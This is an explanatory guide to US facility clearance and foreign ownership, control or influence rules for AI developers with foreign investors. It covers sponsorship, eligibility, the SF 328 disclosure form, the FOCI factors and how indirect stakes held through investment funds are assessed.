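# Facility clearances and foreign ownership rules for AI companies with foreign investors

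## What a facility clearance is and why foreign investment matters

A facility clearance is the US government's decision that a company is eligible for access to classified information, up to a stated level. A company that wants to do classified work needs one in addition to its employees' own security clearances. If a foreign investor, lender or other foreign party has power over the company that could expose classified information or harm classified work, the company cannot get a clearance until it and the government agree on a way to limit that power. These rules apply to all contractors, and they now matter to the companies that build the most advanced AI models because some have raised money from foreign states.

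Suppose an AI developer in California suspects that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. US agencies hold classified reports on the same intelligence service, and the developer's security staff want to read them. A military command would also like the developer's engineers to adapt a model for classified planning. But part of the developer's capital came from a foreign sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state. Such investments exist. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026), for example, described Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

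AI developers have asked for this kind of access. In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its proposals for a national AI plan. In a summary of the proposals, Anthropic (2025) recommended classified communication channels between AI labs and intelligence agencies, and faster security clearances for people in the industry. The government has since moved in the same direction. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks on AI systems, helping companies vet their staff and hardening data centers.

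Government testing of new models gives developers another reason to want access to classified information. The Decoder reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements with AI labs that allow testing in classified environments. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the standards for a voluntary federal review of models' hacking abilities remain classified. To learn in detail how the government will judge its model, a developer presumably needs someone authorized to read those standards. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported discontent among smaller developers over the secrecy.

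The published text of the White House memorandum, which also calls for a classified annex, does not exempt AI companies from the clearance rules. Officials must follow existing law when carrying it out, and it offers help with vetting individuals, not companies. A developer partly owned by a foreign state therefore faces the same rules as any other contractor.

### Classified information, and why the company needs a clearance too

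Only officials with written authority from the President, the Vice President or an agency head can make the original decision to classify information. They choose the level based on the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for contractors, lists the thresholds as damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A company's trade secrets, including model weights, become classified only if the government designates them as classified, however valuable they are.

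Proscribed information is the legal term for five categories of information that carry extra restrictions for foreign-controlled companies: Top Secret information, communications security material, nuclear weapons-related Restricted Data, special access programs and sensitive compartmented information. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes and requires formal access controls. Some of the best reporting on foreign hackers probably falls into this category, so a developer that only wants to read about threats may still face the stricter rules.

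A company needs its own clearance, separate from those of its employees, because the government's investigation of a person does not examine who can hire, fire or instruct them at work. The employer decides which staff need to see a given document, appoints the security officer and runs the building. An owner who can replace the management can change all of this without speaking to a cleared employee.

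The contractor rulebook therefore bars a company's employees from classified information until the government has cleared the company itself. An engineer who held Top Secret eligibility at a weapons laboratory and then joins an uncleared AI developer cannot use that eligibility in the new job. The rulebook also defines access broadly, as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information. This definition can apply to a contractor whose staff have no need to know any secrets, if physical barriers cannot reasonably keep them from seeing or overhearing some.

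As an exception, agencies can still give classified information they control to any individual they choose, outside the contractor program. An executive can therefore, in principle, hear a classified briefing while the company remains uncleared. That may be enough for a warning about an intruder, but it is a poor basis for a contract that would put dozens of engineers to work on classified data.

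### The National Industrial Security Program

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which President George H. W. Bush set up on January 6, 1993, governs facility clearances and the related foreign ownership rules. *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which the National Archives publishes with its later amendments, required contractors to protect classified information as well as the executive branch protects its own, under a single set of rules. The order also states that redundant and overlapping requirements impede the country's economic and technological interests. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* lists cost savings as a purpose of the program alongside protecting secrets.

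That office monitors the program and writes directives that bind the agencies, while the National Security Council sets overall policy. Day-to-day authority lies with five cognizant security agencies, the bodies that can clear companies and inspect them:

- The Department of Defense (also styled the Department of War since 2025) is the program's executive agent and handles most contractors.
- The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control access to nuclear information under their own programs.
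- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence controls access to intelligence sources and methods, including sensitive compartmented information.
- The Department of Homeland Security runs a separate program that shares classified cyber-threat information with operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants.

An agency outside this group must generally use the Department of Defense's services to release classified material to a contractor. The Commerce Department is one such agency, so if its AI testing center wanted to give a developer classified material under a contract, the Department of Defense would handle the developer's clearance. The Central Intelligence Agency instead comes under the Director of National Intelligence. A developer with several government customers could therefore deal with more than one authority, although the agencies aim to settle on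 one per company and generally do not repeat each other's work.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, processes most facility clearances and most reviews of foreign ownership.

Two regulations in title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations give the details. Agencies follow part 2004, *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), which covers how they decide whether a company is eligible and what they must do about foreign owners. Contractors follow part 117, the operating manual that the Department of Defense issues with the agreement of the other four cognizant agencies. The two parts overlap heavily. A company's lawyers will mostly work from part 117, but part 2004 is often the better guide to what officials are allowed to approve.

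### Clearing a person, a company and a place

"Getting cleared" can mean three different things, and much confusion about AI companies and classified work comes from mixing them up.

A personnel clearance is a finding that an individual is eligible for access to classified information up to a given level. Under part 117, an eligible employee can see a particular file only if they also need the information for the job, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and work for a company whose own clearance is at least as high. Companies may not build up a pool of cleared staff in the hope of future contracts. Non-citizens can receive only a limited authorization, no higher than Secret, and only if they have rare expertise that is urgently needed for a specific contract and no suitable citizen is readily available. This constrains research teams that recruit worldwide.

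A facility clearance is a clearance granted to a company. Despite the name, the government mainly evaluates a legal entity and the people who own and run it, so the regulations' other term, "entity eligibility determination", is more accurate. A facility clearance lets the company's cleared staff have access to classified information, but under Part 2004 the company may possess classified material only after the agency separately approves its ability to safeguard it. A company can therefore hold a facility clearance for years without keeping any classified material on its premises, if its employees do their classified work at government sites or in another contractor's offices.

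A company needs approval to use its own rooms and computers for classified work. Storage approval, which the regulations call a safeguarding capability, allows the company to keep classified material up to a certain level at a site. It doesn't cover the office network, because computers need separate authorization before they can process classified information. Sensitive compartmented information generally requires a specially accredited room or building, called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF).

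A company or person can hold one of these permissions without holding the next. An individual can have a personnel clearance while their employer has no facility clearance, a cleared company can lack storage approval, and a site with approved storage can lack an approved computer. But the later permissions depend on the earlier ones. A company needs a facility clearance to get storage approval, and its most senior manager and security officials must qualify for personnel clearances before it can get a facility clearance.

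The California developer's security staff could read the threat reports at a government office once they and the company had clearances. Keeping a copy at headquarters would require storage approval. Feeding the reports to a model on the company's own servers would also require an authorized computer system, which may be the most useful permission for an AI company because its product runs on computers. The foreign investment matters because it can prevent the company from getting a facility clearance. Without that clearance, the company cannot get storage or computer approval, regardless of its physical security. Faster clearances for individuals, of the kind Anthropic requested, would reduce the wait for staff but would not resolve the ownership question.

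### What foreign ownership, control or influence means

The regulations define a foreign interest broadly as any foreign government or its representative, any business organized under foreign law, or any person who is not a US citizen or national. A Canadian pension fund is a foreign interest, and so is a French engineer who owns shares and has lived in Chicago for twenty years. The definition covers allies and adversaries alike, but officials consider the difference later, when they weigh how much a particular foreign interest matters.

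Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is narrower. Under part 2004, a US company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of classified work. This power counts even if it is indirect or has never been used, and it may come from a contract or a say in choosing directors as well as from shares. The definition sets no ownership percentage, so a small stake with a right to appoint a director could be a bigger problem than a larger stake with no rights attached.

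Harm to a classified project's performance deserves as much attention as leaks. A foreign owner could wreck the project without seeing any secrets, by cutting its budget or moving its best engineers elsewhere. To address a related concern about AI, the 2026 White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify a system on which US forces depend.

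The regulations provide for mitigation, a binding arrangement that limits the foreign interest's power enough for the company to hold a clearance. These arrangements range in strictness from a board resolution that formally keeps a minority shareholder away from classified matters to a transfer of the foreign owner's voting rights to US citizens whom the government has approved. An applicant that DCSA finds to be under FOCI is ineligible for a clearance until such measures are in place. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while negotiating mitigation in good faith, as long as nothing indicates that classified information is at risk.

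### Why the United States allows foreign investment in cleared companies

Companies with foreign investors may still be allowed to do classified work. Under part 117, the United States intends to allow foreign investment where national security permits, because it can help maintain "the vitality of the U.S. industrial base". This policy follows from the 1993 order, which requires the program to promote the country's economic and technological interests as well as guard its secrets. Barring all companies with foreign investors from classified work would force companies to choose between that work and foreign capital, and the government would lose those that chose the capital.

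That reasoning applies especially to AI. The White House memorandum criticizes earlier administrations for fostering dependence on single vendors, and it orders defense and intelligence agencies to update their procurement so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. Few companies build such models, so excluding every one with a foreign shareholder would leave agencies with fewer suppliers to choose from.

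A company with foreign investors still has no right to a clearance. Once officials find FOCI, their primary consideration under part 117 is protecting classified information, and the government may deny or revoke a clearance if lesser safeguards are not enough. Officials must also consider whether a foreign government owns or controls the company "in whole or in part", so the review covers even a sovereign wealth fund's minority stake.

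## How a company gets and keeps a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance; someone else has to request it. An AI developer with a foreign investor therefore cannot ask the government to review the investment and clear the company. Section 117.9 of the contractor rulebook, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, governs the process from that request to the possible loss of the clearance. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

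### Finding a sponsor

A government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance can sponsor a company. The company must need access to classified information for a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign government. The sponsor may request the clearance at any stage of a contract or other agreement, including bidding, if the company needs that access to take part in that stage.

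A company usually shows that it needs a clearance with DD Form 254, on which an agency specifies what classified information the contractor will receive and how the contractor must protect it. A sensitive contract does not justify a clearance unless it involves classified information. Jones warns in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide for employers, that DCSA drops cases in which the contract calls only for background checks or entry to a military base.

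Newcomers therefore need classified work to get a facility clearance (FCL), but they can't do that work without one. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), prepared for the Department of Defense, documented this problem through interviews and questionnaires. One interviewee said, "Can't bid without FCL; can't get FCL without award."

The first half of that complaint overstates the law. According to Jones, a prospective subcontractor can bid without a clearance if nothing in the bidding stage is classified. It can win the contract and then find its sponsor. But it can't start the classified work until it has the clearance, so a customer in a hurry has good reason to choose a rival that already has one. Smaller companies told MITRE that large contractors favor subcontractors with clearances.

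Sponsorship during bidding is meant for competitions in which companies must read classified requirements to write their proposals. These bidders need access before they win a contract, and the rules allow agencies to issue a DD Form 254 before the award. But companies of all sizes told MITRE that agencies rarely do so. Six interviewees said contracting staff were unprepared to sponsor companies or did not know how. The competition may also well close before the clearance is granted. Jones points to a provision that keeps the application going in that case, so a company that misses one contract may be ready for the next.

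If the bidding documents contain nothing classified, the company has to wait until after the award to be sponsored. Jones reports that in 2022 DCSA listed requests to sponsor such companies before the award among its top five reasons for rejecting sponsorships. MITRE recommends that agencies prepare the form for every classified contract by the time they invite bids. This would help companies whose customers are willing to sponsor them, but companies that don't need classified access to bid would still have to wait.

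MITRE's evidence comes mainly from companies with complaints about the system. The study counts 6,734 companies, but most took part only through industry groups and security firms. Only five of the 105 organizations MITRE dealt with directly were nontraditional defense contractors, the category closest to an AI developer.

The leading AI developers probably find this easier than most newcomers do, because the White House's push for several suppliers gives agencies a reason to do the paperwork. A smaller AI company may have to rely on an established defense contractor to sponsor it. Some of MITRE's interviewees thought this route more efficient, because contractors understand the process better than many officials do. Others said that the sponsored company accepts a lower profit margin and may have to let the sponsor see its intellectual property. That disclosure would be a serious drawback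 for a company whose main asset is a model.

### Whether threat intelligence counts as a need

The California developer from the previous section wants to read classified reports about hackers who may be after its model weights. Section 117.9 does not mention this situation, but wanting to read the reports is probably not enough to qualify for a facility clearance, because the need for access must arise from a government requirement. Protecting the weights is primarily the company's own responsibility.

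The text refers to agreements as well as contracts, so an agency that wanted the developer to receive intelligence for the government's purposes could plausibly write that into a formal partnership agreement and sponsor the company on that basis. The partnerships that the White House memorandum calls for might qualify.

The Department of Homeland Security has a separate program for sharing threat information. Under the regulatory definition that MITRE quotes, approval for that program is not equivalent to a facility clearance. The program's existence suggests that wanting threat reports is not enough to get an ordinary clearance, since there would otherwise be less reason for a separate program. A developer that wants only threat intelligence should therefore get an agency's commitment to sponsor it before spending much on an application.

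### The eligibility conditions

A sponsor gets the company into the process, but DCSA still decides whether the company qualifies. Under the text in eCFR, the company must:

- need access to classified information for a legitimate government requirement, in a way that is consistent with US national security interests;
- exist under the laws of the United States, a state, the District of Columbia, an organized US territory or a federally acknowledged tribe;
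- be located in the United States or its territories;
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings;
- have a senior management official, a security officer and an insider threat official who are eligible for access to classified information and free to take part in government contracts;
- not be under FOCI to a degree that would make a clearance inconsistent with the national interest;
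- have enough authorized and cleared employees to carry out the security rules;
- pose no unacceptable risk to national security interests; and
- meet any other requirements in law or policy for access to classified information.

A developer incorporated in Delaware with its headquarters in San Francisco already meets the second and third conditions. A developer incorporated in London or Paris cannot meet them, even though Britain and France are close US allies, and would need a separate US company. The conditions on foreign influence and national security risk depend on officials' judgment. The company reports its foreign ties on a standard form, the SF 328, but cannot tell from the form alone whether it will pass.

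If the applicant has a parent company, DCSA assesses the two separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance too. If it does, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's.

### Which executives and directors need clearances

Three officials must always be eligible for access to classified information. The senior management official is the employee with ultimate authority over the company's operations, usually the chief executive. The facility security officer manages the protection of classified information, and the insider threat program senior official is responsible for detecting employees who might misuse their access. One person may hold more than one of these posts. MITRE recommends adding the manager responsible for the security of classified computer systems as a fourth required official, because none of the existing posts requires cybersecurity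 expertise.

These officials belong to a wider group called key management personnel. It includes anyone with a majority stake and anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence the company's management or its classified work. Jones interprets this to include even a silent investor with a veto on the board.

DCSA decides which other members of the group need clearances. It may let the company exclude the rest from classified information through a board resolution worded as the regulations prescribe. The company can't make this decision itself, so Jones advises collecting background information from every investor-director who might need a clearance. The minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the program's government-industry advisory committee record an industry member's complaint that a government-wide policy on clearances for key managers had been in development for more than three years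 (NISPPAC, 2026).

Excluding a director from classified information doesn't resolve concerns about foreign influence, because the director can still vote. A foreign investor's representative could agree never to see a classified document and still help decide the company's budget or choose its chief executive.

**A chief executive who is not a US citizen** is a harder problem. Section 117.9 states a citizenship requirement only for the security officer and the insider threat official, but the senior management official must also be eligible for access. Non-citizens can receive only the limited authorization described earlier, which is not a personnel clearance. The company cannot exclude this official permanently, because it would then fail one of the eligibility conditions. It has to put a citizen in charge or wait for the chief executive to become one. Giving a citizen colleague the title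 would not help if the chief executive kept ultimate authority.

If a non-citizen founder holds a less senior post, the company can ask DCSA to accept a formal exclusion. Officials still consider the founder's shares and influence in the foreign ownership review. A foreign-born founder who has become a US citizen can hold any of the three posts, subject to the same background investigation as anyone else.

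When a company that already has a clearance appoints a new chief executive, the board may temporarily exclude that person while the government investigates. A cleared employee must carry out the chief executive's security duties in the meantime. The company can't do this for a new security officer or insider threat official, so it needs a cleared replacement ready before the current one leaves.

### How long it takes

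DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance, explaining in a statement quoted by Jones that it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables". The table gives the nearest figures from Jones, MITRE, GAO's audit for Congress *Industrial Security* (2026), and ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026).

| Measure | Figure | Date or period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
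| Cleared facilities | More than 12,500 | November 2024 | GAO |
| Facility clearances issued | 1,132 | Fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) | Jones |
| Pending facility clearance cases | 247, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts | Fiscal 2025 | Jones |
| Packages that DCSA returned as incomplete | 67% of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 a year | December 2025 | Jones |
| Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 227 days, fastest 90% of cases | October to December 2025 | ClearanceJobs |
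| Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 156 days, fastest 90% of cases | October to December 2025 | ClearanceJobs |
| Foreign ownership review and mitigation | Commonly 40 weeks or more | Interviews from July to November 2025 | MITRE |

Cleared facilities outnumber cleared companies because a company with several sites may need a clearance for each.

Once its sponsorship is accepted, the company receives a welcome email. From that date, it has 20 days to submit its forms and governance documents, and 45 days to submit fingerprints and investigation requests for the executives who need clearances. The investigations take much longer. If the chief executive has never held a clearance, the 45 days plus the Top Secret figure in the table come to about nine months. A foreign ownership review could take just as long, though the two can presumably overlap in part.

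Nine months is a rough guide. DCSA has since begun reporting the average for all cases, and ClearanceJobs cautions that the new Top Secret figure of 243 days can't be compared with older numbers. GAO separately reviewed personnel clearances across several agencies and found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate.

Incomplete applications cause much of the delay. According to 2023 figures reported by JD Supra, DCSA rejected more than half of sponsorship packages and 70 percent of packages for new or upgraded clearances. Packages for new or upgraded clearances went through an average of 2.5 rounds of review. The 67 percent in the table combines different types of package, so it does not show whether matters have improved. Officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions contain errors or gaps, and industry did not dispute this. But companies complained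 that DCSA points out errors a few at a time, so each correction leads to another round.

The first mistake on DCSA's list especially matters to AI developers. According to Jones, companies send charts of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of their owners, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. A developer that has raised money in many rounds, some of it through investment vehicles with their own foreign backers, may need weeks to draw an ownership chart. It can draw the chart before it has a sponsor, and probably should, because the first deadline falls after 20 days.

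A government shutdown can also delay an application. On October 31, 2025, a month into that year's shutdown, DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2025) announced that the agency would begin processing facility clearances for companies supporting excepted activities, the work that continues during a shutdown. Other applicants apparently had to wait.

DCSA is trying to speed up the clearance process. NISPPAC's March 2026 minutes record that a new applicants' handbook, meant to reduce rejections, was in draft. DCSA also plans a computer system that would allow "rapid, risk-tiered facility clearances", though Jones reports that the part for facility clearances is not due until fiscal 2028. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is trying to use AI for small decisions in background checks, with a human reviewing the results.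 A developer that applies now should plan around the current system.

### Interim clearances

DCSA may, entirely at its discretion, grant an interim facility clearance while the full investigations continue. Section 117.9 sets no criteria for this decision, but Jones traces the criteria used in practice to a 2021 DCSA handbook. Under those criteria, the company must have no unmitigated foreign ownership, its key managers must have at least interim clearances at the right level, and it must have completed an orientation.

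The first criterion makes an interim clearance a poor shortcut for a developer whose foreign investors put it under FOCI. DCSA will withdraw an interim clearance if the company cannot or will not complete the requirements for a final one, or if a key manager loses an interim personnel clearance and the company doesn't remove that person from the post.

### Keeping the clearance

A final facility clearance has no expiry date, but the company must continue to meet the eligibility conditions. It must report changes in its ownership, key managers and sites through DCSA's online system. Contractors told MITRE that the system blocks further reports while DCSA reviews the last one, which can take from days to more than a year. Some companies therefore delay reporting a change until they can combine it with others, so DCSA learns of it late.

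This could cause real difficulty for AI developers because they raise money often. A developer could close a second funding round while its report on the first is still blocking the system from accepting another. The developer would be wise to tell its DCSA representative about the second round directly as well. At the March 2026 meeting, an industry member asked DCSA to extend the 30-day limit for reporting significant changes in foreign ownership or influence.

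DCSA also inspects cleared companies, normally every 12 months if they keep classified material on site or operate under a foreign ownership mitigation arrangement, and every 18 months otherwise, according to GAO. It completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025 with an industrial security staff of 479. Jones says it reaches only about half of the facilities that need an annual assessment. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed. On paper, a developer with foreign investors gets closer attention than most contractors, but DCSA may not always review it on schedule.

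### Losing the clearance

A company can lose all or part of its clearance in three ways.

**Invalidation** is a temporary sanction that DCSA can impose when a change at the company, or a failure to follow the rules, affects the company's ability to protect classified information. During this time, the company cannot bid on or receive new classified contracts, but it may continue existing classified work if the contracting agency agrees. This gives it time to fix the problem. A new foreign investment that puts the company under FOCI could lead to invalidation if the company does not deal with it promptly.

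DCSA can use **administrative termination** to end the clearance of a company that has done nothing wrong but no longer needs access to classified information. DCSA consults the contracting agencies first. The company can also request termination itself. An AI developer whose only classified contract ended could lose its clearance and need a new sponsor before doing classified work again.

**Revocation** is very rare and is for a company that cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the security rules. Jones cites DCSA budget figures showing 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal 2025, although GAO counted 815 security violations that were open at some point that year. DCSA evidently prefers to have companies correct their failings.

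After its clearance is terminated or revoked, the company must return all its classified material to the contracting agency or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. A developer that had trained a version of its model on classified data would presumably have to give up that version too.

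## How the government judges foreign ownership, control or influence

DCSA assesses FOCI by looking at what a foreign interest could do to the company, and the size of the foreign stake is only part of the evidence. The company first reports its foreign ties on the SF 328. Officials then weigh eight factors together to decide whether the company is under FOCI, how much risk that creates, and what restrictions would make the risk acceptable.

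### The legal test

Agencies apply the two-part test in section 2004.34, published in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. The first part, as defined earlier, is that a foreign interest has power over the company's management or operations that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The second part covers how the foreign interest may exercise that power, which can be directly or indirectly, through shares, contracts or similar means, or through influence over the choice of at least one director. The test also covers power held "prospectively", meaning that the foreign interest does not use it now but could.

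An investor's good behavior does not by itself rule out foreign ownership, control or influence, because power counts even if it is unused. A fund that has never used its veto over the choice of chief executive still has the veto. But the power must also be capable of causing one of the two harms. A right to block a change of company name would be unlikely to cause either.

The version of the test for contractors, in section 117.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations, differs in one place. Its first part also refers to a foreign interest, but its second part requires that "the foreign government" be exercising the power or able to exercise it. Read literally, the test would not cover a company owned by a private German manufacturer unless the German government could use the manufacturer's power.

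The difference is almost certainly a drafting error. The stated purpose of Section 117.11 is to stop "foreign firms" from undermining US security. The section also lists government ownership as one of the eight factors, which would make little sense if every case already required a foreign government. DCSA's public explanation, *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*, refers only to a foreign interest. A privately owned company could raise the wording in a dispute, but would be unwise to plan its financing around it. The difference hardly matters for a sovereign wealth fund, which belongs to a government.

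### What the company must report

The government recently tightened the SF 328. DCSA approved a new version on May 1, 2025, and required it for filings from May 12 (Debevoise, 2025). Squire Patton Boggs' *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328 (Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests)* called the changes the first major ones in recent memory. GSA's official download page, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), lists a newer edition dated February 2026. Jones, in *FOCI and the SF-328*, wrote that this edition has nine questions and gave the same percentage thresholds for ownership and revenue.

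The table follows the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025).

| Question | What the company must disclose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct or indirect foreign ownership of any class of shares, or of the capital committed to the company | 5% |
| 1, supporting details | Voting shares registered in "nominee" or "street" names, which do not identify the real owner | 5% of any class |
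| 2 | The company's own stakes in foreign businesses | 10% |
| 3 | Foreign directors and managers | Any |
| 4 | Foreign power to choose or remove directors or managers, or to control any company decision | Any, used or unused |
| 5 | Contracts, grants, side letters and other arrangements with foreign persons | Any |
| 6 | Debts and other obligations to foreign persons | Any |
| 7a | Revenue or net income from a single foreign person in the last fiscal year | 5% |
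| 7b | Revenue or net income from all foreign persons combined in that year | 15% |
| 8 | Directors or managers who also work for, advise or represent foreign persons | Any |
| 9 | Anything else that could let a foreign person expose government information or harm government contracts | Any |

The Department of Defense's older *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2018) had ten questions. Its thresholds were 30% for combined foreign income and 10% for nominee shares, so companies that could answer "no" on that form may now have to answer "yes". Dechert's *Dealmakers on Notice* adds that the new instructions spell out expectations that DCSA reviewers often used to convey only through rounds of questions.

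A "yes" answer leads to a closer review but does not disqualify the company. Even an AI developer with one paying customer in Canada must answer "yes" to question 5. DCSA can also review a company that answered "no" to every question if it learns of a possible problem from another source.

Several of the questions reach further than they first appear to:

- **Share classes.** The 5% threshold in question 1 applies to each class of stock. Startups often issue a new class in each funding round. If one class makes up 4% of a developer's stock and a foreign fund buys a tenth of that class, the fund owns only 0.4% of the company but 10% of the class. The company must answer "yes".
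- **Investors from the same country.** The company must identify investors from one country, or from affiliated entities, that together hold 5% or more. Jones takes this to mean that no single holding has to cross the line. Two funds from the same country with 3% each would therefore need disclosure.
- **Foreign managers.** The form's definition of management positions includes "managers" and sets no minimum seniority. A developer whose research leads are not US citizens should ask DCSA how far down the organization question 3 goes.
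- **Ordinary business.** Question 5 covers visa sponsorships and technology-sharing agreements as well as sales. A company with many small foreign contracts may summarize them by country if they are unrelated to defense or nuclear work and bring in less than 5% of gross income. It must still name foreign suppliers whose products it uses in government contracts, and foreign firms that provide services such as recruiting or IT.
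- **Shared directors.** Each director or manager with a foreign affiliation must complete a separate statement. It covers the share of working time they give to the foreign organization, how often they visit it and whether they have ever registered as a foreign government's agent.

The company doesn't have to ask every customer about its nationality, but it must make reasonable efforts to know whom it deals with. An authorized officer certifies the answers. Knowingly making a false statement is a crime, and the company can lose its clearance if it omits information.

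The government estimates that the form takes an average of 100 minutes to complete. Jones calls this a minimum, because a company with real foreign ownership must attach its shareholder agreements, ownership tables and charts. Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would extend the form beyond classified work to certain other defense contracts.

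### The eight factors

Officials consider the following factors "in the aggregate", according to the Code of Federal Regulations:

1. any record of economic or government espionage against US targets;
2. any enforcement action for transferring technology without permission;
3. the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts;
4. the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see;
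5. the source, nature and extent of the foreign involvement, including whether foreign interests hold a majority or a minority, at each level of ownership up to the ultimate parent;
6. the nature of any relevant agreements between governments on security and the exchange of information;
7. ownership or control by a foreign government, in whole or in part; and
8. anything else that shows foreign interests could control or influence the company.

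Officials can apply these factors to the company, its foreign investors and those investors' governments. A privately owned fund with a clean record may therefore face more suspicion if its home government spies on American companies. A security agreement between that government and the United States would help the fund, because the two countries would already have rules for protecting each other's secrets, but it would not exempt the fund from review.

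The fourth factor requires DCSA to consider a company's ownership together with its work. The same foreign shareholder may pose an acceptable risk when a developer adapts a model to plan spare parts deliveries, but too much risk when the developer's staff would read reports from human spies. A favorable decision for a developer's first contract may therefore not carry over to more sensitive work.

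The regulations do not weight the factors and, like the definition of FOCI, set no decisive percentage of foreign ownership. The thresholds on the SF 328 only determine what the company must report, and a holding below 5% may still be reportable under question 4 if it carries power over the company's decisions. According to White & Case's 2023 *FOCI Update*, DCSA has since 2015 shifted its focus from the degree of foreign ownership to an overall judgment of risk.

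This makes the outcome hard for companies to predict, but a fixed cutoff would be easy to exploit. If the cutoff were 10%, an investor could buy 9.9% and negotiate for a board seat and a veto.

DCSA may also require a company to limit foreign influence when the investor lacks voting power. White & Case describes a board resolution as the standard remedy even for minority investors with no right to a board seat.

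The firm lists five review stages for new applicants, through DCSA's clearance branch, a field office, a business analysis unit, a mitigation strategy unit and a regional office. In its experience, cases involving FOCI generally took more than a year, somewhat longer than MITRE's interviewees commonly reported.

### Looking through investment funds

Much of the money in AI companies comes through investment funds. Typically, a general partner manages the fund, and limited partners, which may include sovereign wealth funds, supply most of the capital. The developer's shareholder list may therefore show a Delaware partnership even if most of the money came from abroad.

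Suppose a fund holds 12% of an AI developer, and a foreign state supplied 60% of the fund's capital. The state's indirect economic share is

12% × 60% = 7.2%.

If someone bought the developer for $100 billion, about $7.2 billion of the proceeds would be attributable to the state's capital, before accounting for the manager's fees and any special share rights.

The form's instructions give no formula for indirect ownership. But question 1 covers indirect holdings of 5% or more, so the developer should answer "yes" even if Americans run the fund. If the state had supplied only 40% of the fund's capital, its indirect share of the developer would be 4.8%, just below the threshold. The developer might still have to answer "yes", because the form treats any entity that a foreign person controls, or could control, as a foreign person itself. If the state controls the fund, the developer must report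 the fund's whole 12%.

The 7.2% measures how much the state stands to gain or lose financially. FOCI depends on the state's power over the developer, which may be much larger or smaller than 7.2%. The table compares three versions of the example, assuming every share of the developer carries one vote.

| Who runs the fund | State's share of the fund's capital | State's economic share of the developer | Votes the state could direct |
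|---|---|---|---|
| An independent US manager whom the state cannot dismiss or instruct | 60% | 7.2% | None |
| A US manager whom the state can dismiss at any time | 60% | 7.2% | Effectively up to 12% |
| A manager that the state owns | 5% | 0.6% | 12% |

In the third version, the state has the smallest financial interest, but it firmly controls the fund's votes and would control any right the fund has to appoint a director. Multiplying the percentages would not show this control.

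Unequal voting rights among the developer's own shares can widen the gap. If the fund's 12% carried ten votes per share and all other shares carried one, the fund would have about 58% of the votes. If the fund's shares carried no votes, it might still hold a contractual veto. The SF 328 therefore requires companies to report voting rights and equity separately, and to draw separate charts of ownership and control if the two differ.

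To judge whether a manager is independent, officials would need to know who can dismiss the manager, who approves investments and what information the limited partners receive. White & Case reports that DCSA expects companies to identify both general and limited partners in private equity and venture capital investments. DCSA also expects them to disclose a foreign investor's right to send an observer to board meetings. An observer can't vote but may hear the company's plans and try to influence the directors.

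Even a manager with full legal independence may want to please a state that supplied 60% of the capital, especially if the manager hopes to raise another fund from it. The eighth factor is broad enough for officials to consider that incentive. So although the first row of the table describes the safest version of the example, it would not guarantee a finding that the developer is free of FOCI.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk, considers similar questions. JD Supra's *Definition of Foreign Person and Application to Investment Entities* explains that CFIUS looks at where a fund and its manager are based, and at its investors' stakes, governance rights and access to information. Another CFIUS rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, exempts some investments by foreign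 limited partners, depending partly on how the fund is managed. CFIUS and DCSA run separate reviews, and approval by one does not determine the outcome of the other.

The SF 328 uses CFIUS's definition of a foreign person, under which, according to JD Supra, foreign incorporation alone is generally not enough to make an entity foreign. The FOCI test uses the term "foreign interest", which includes every business organized under foreign law. A fund registered in the Cayman Islands but run from New York might therefore fall outside the form's definition and still be a foreign interest. The developer would be safer disclosing it.

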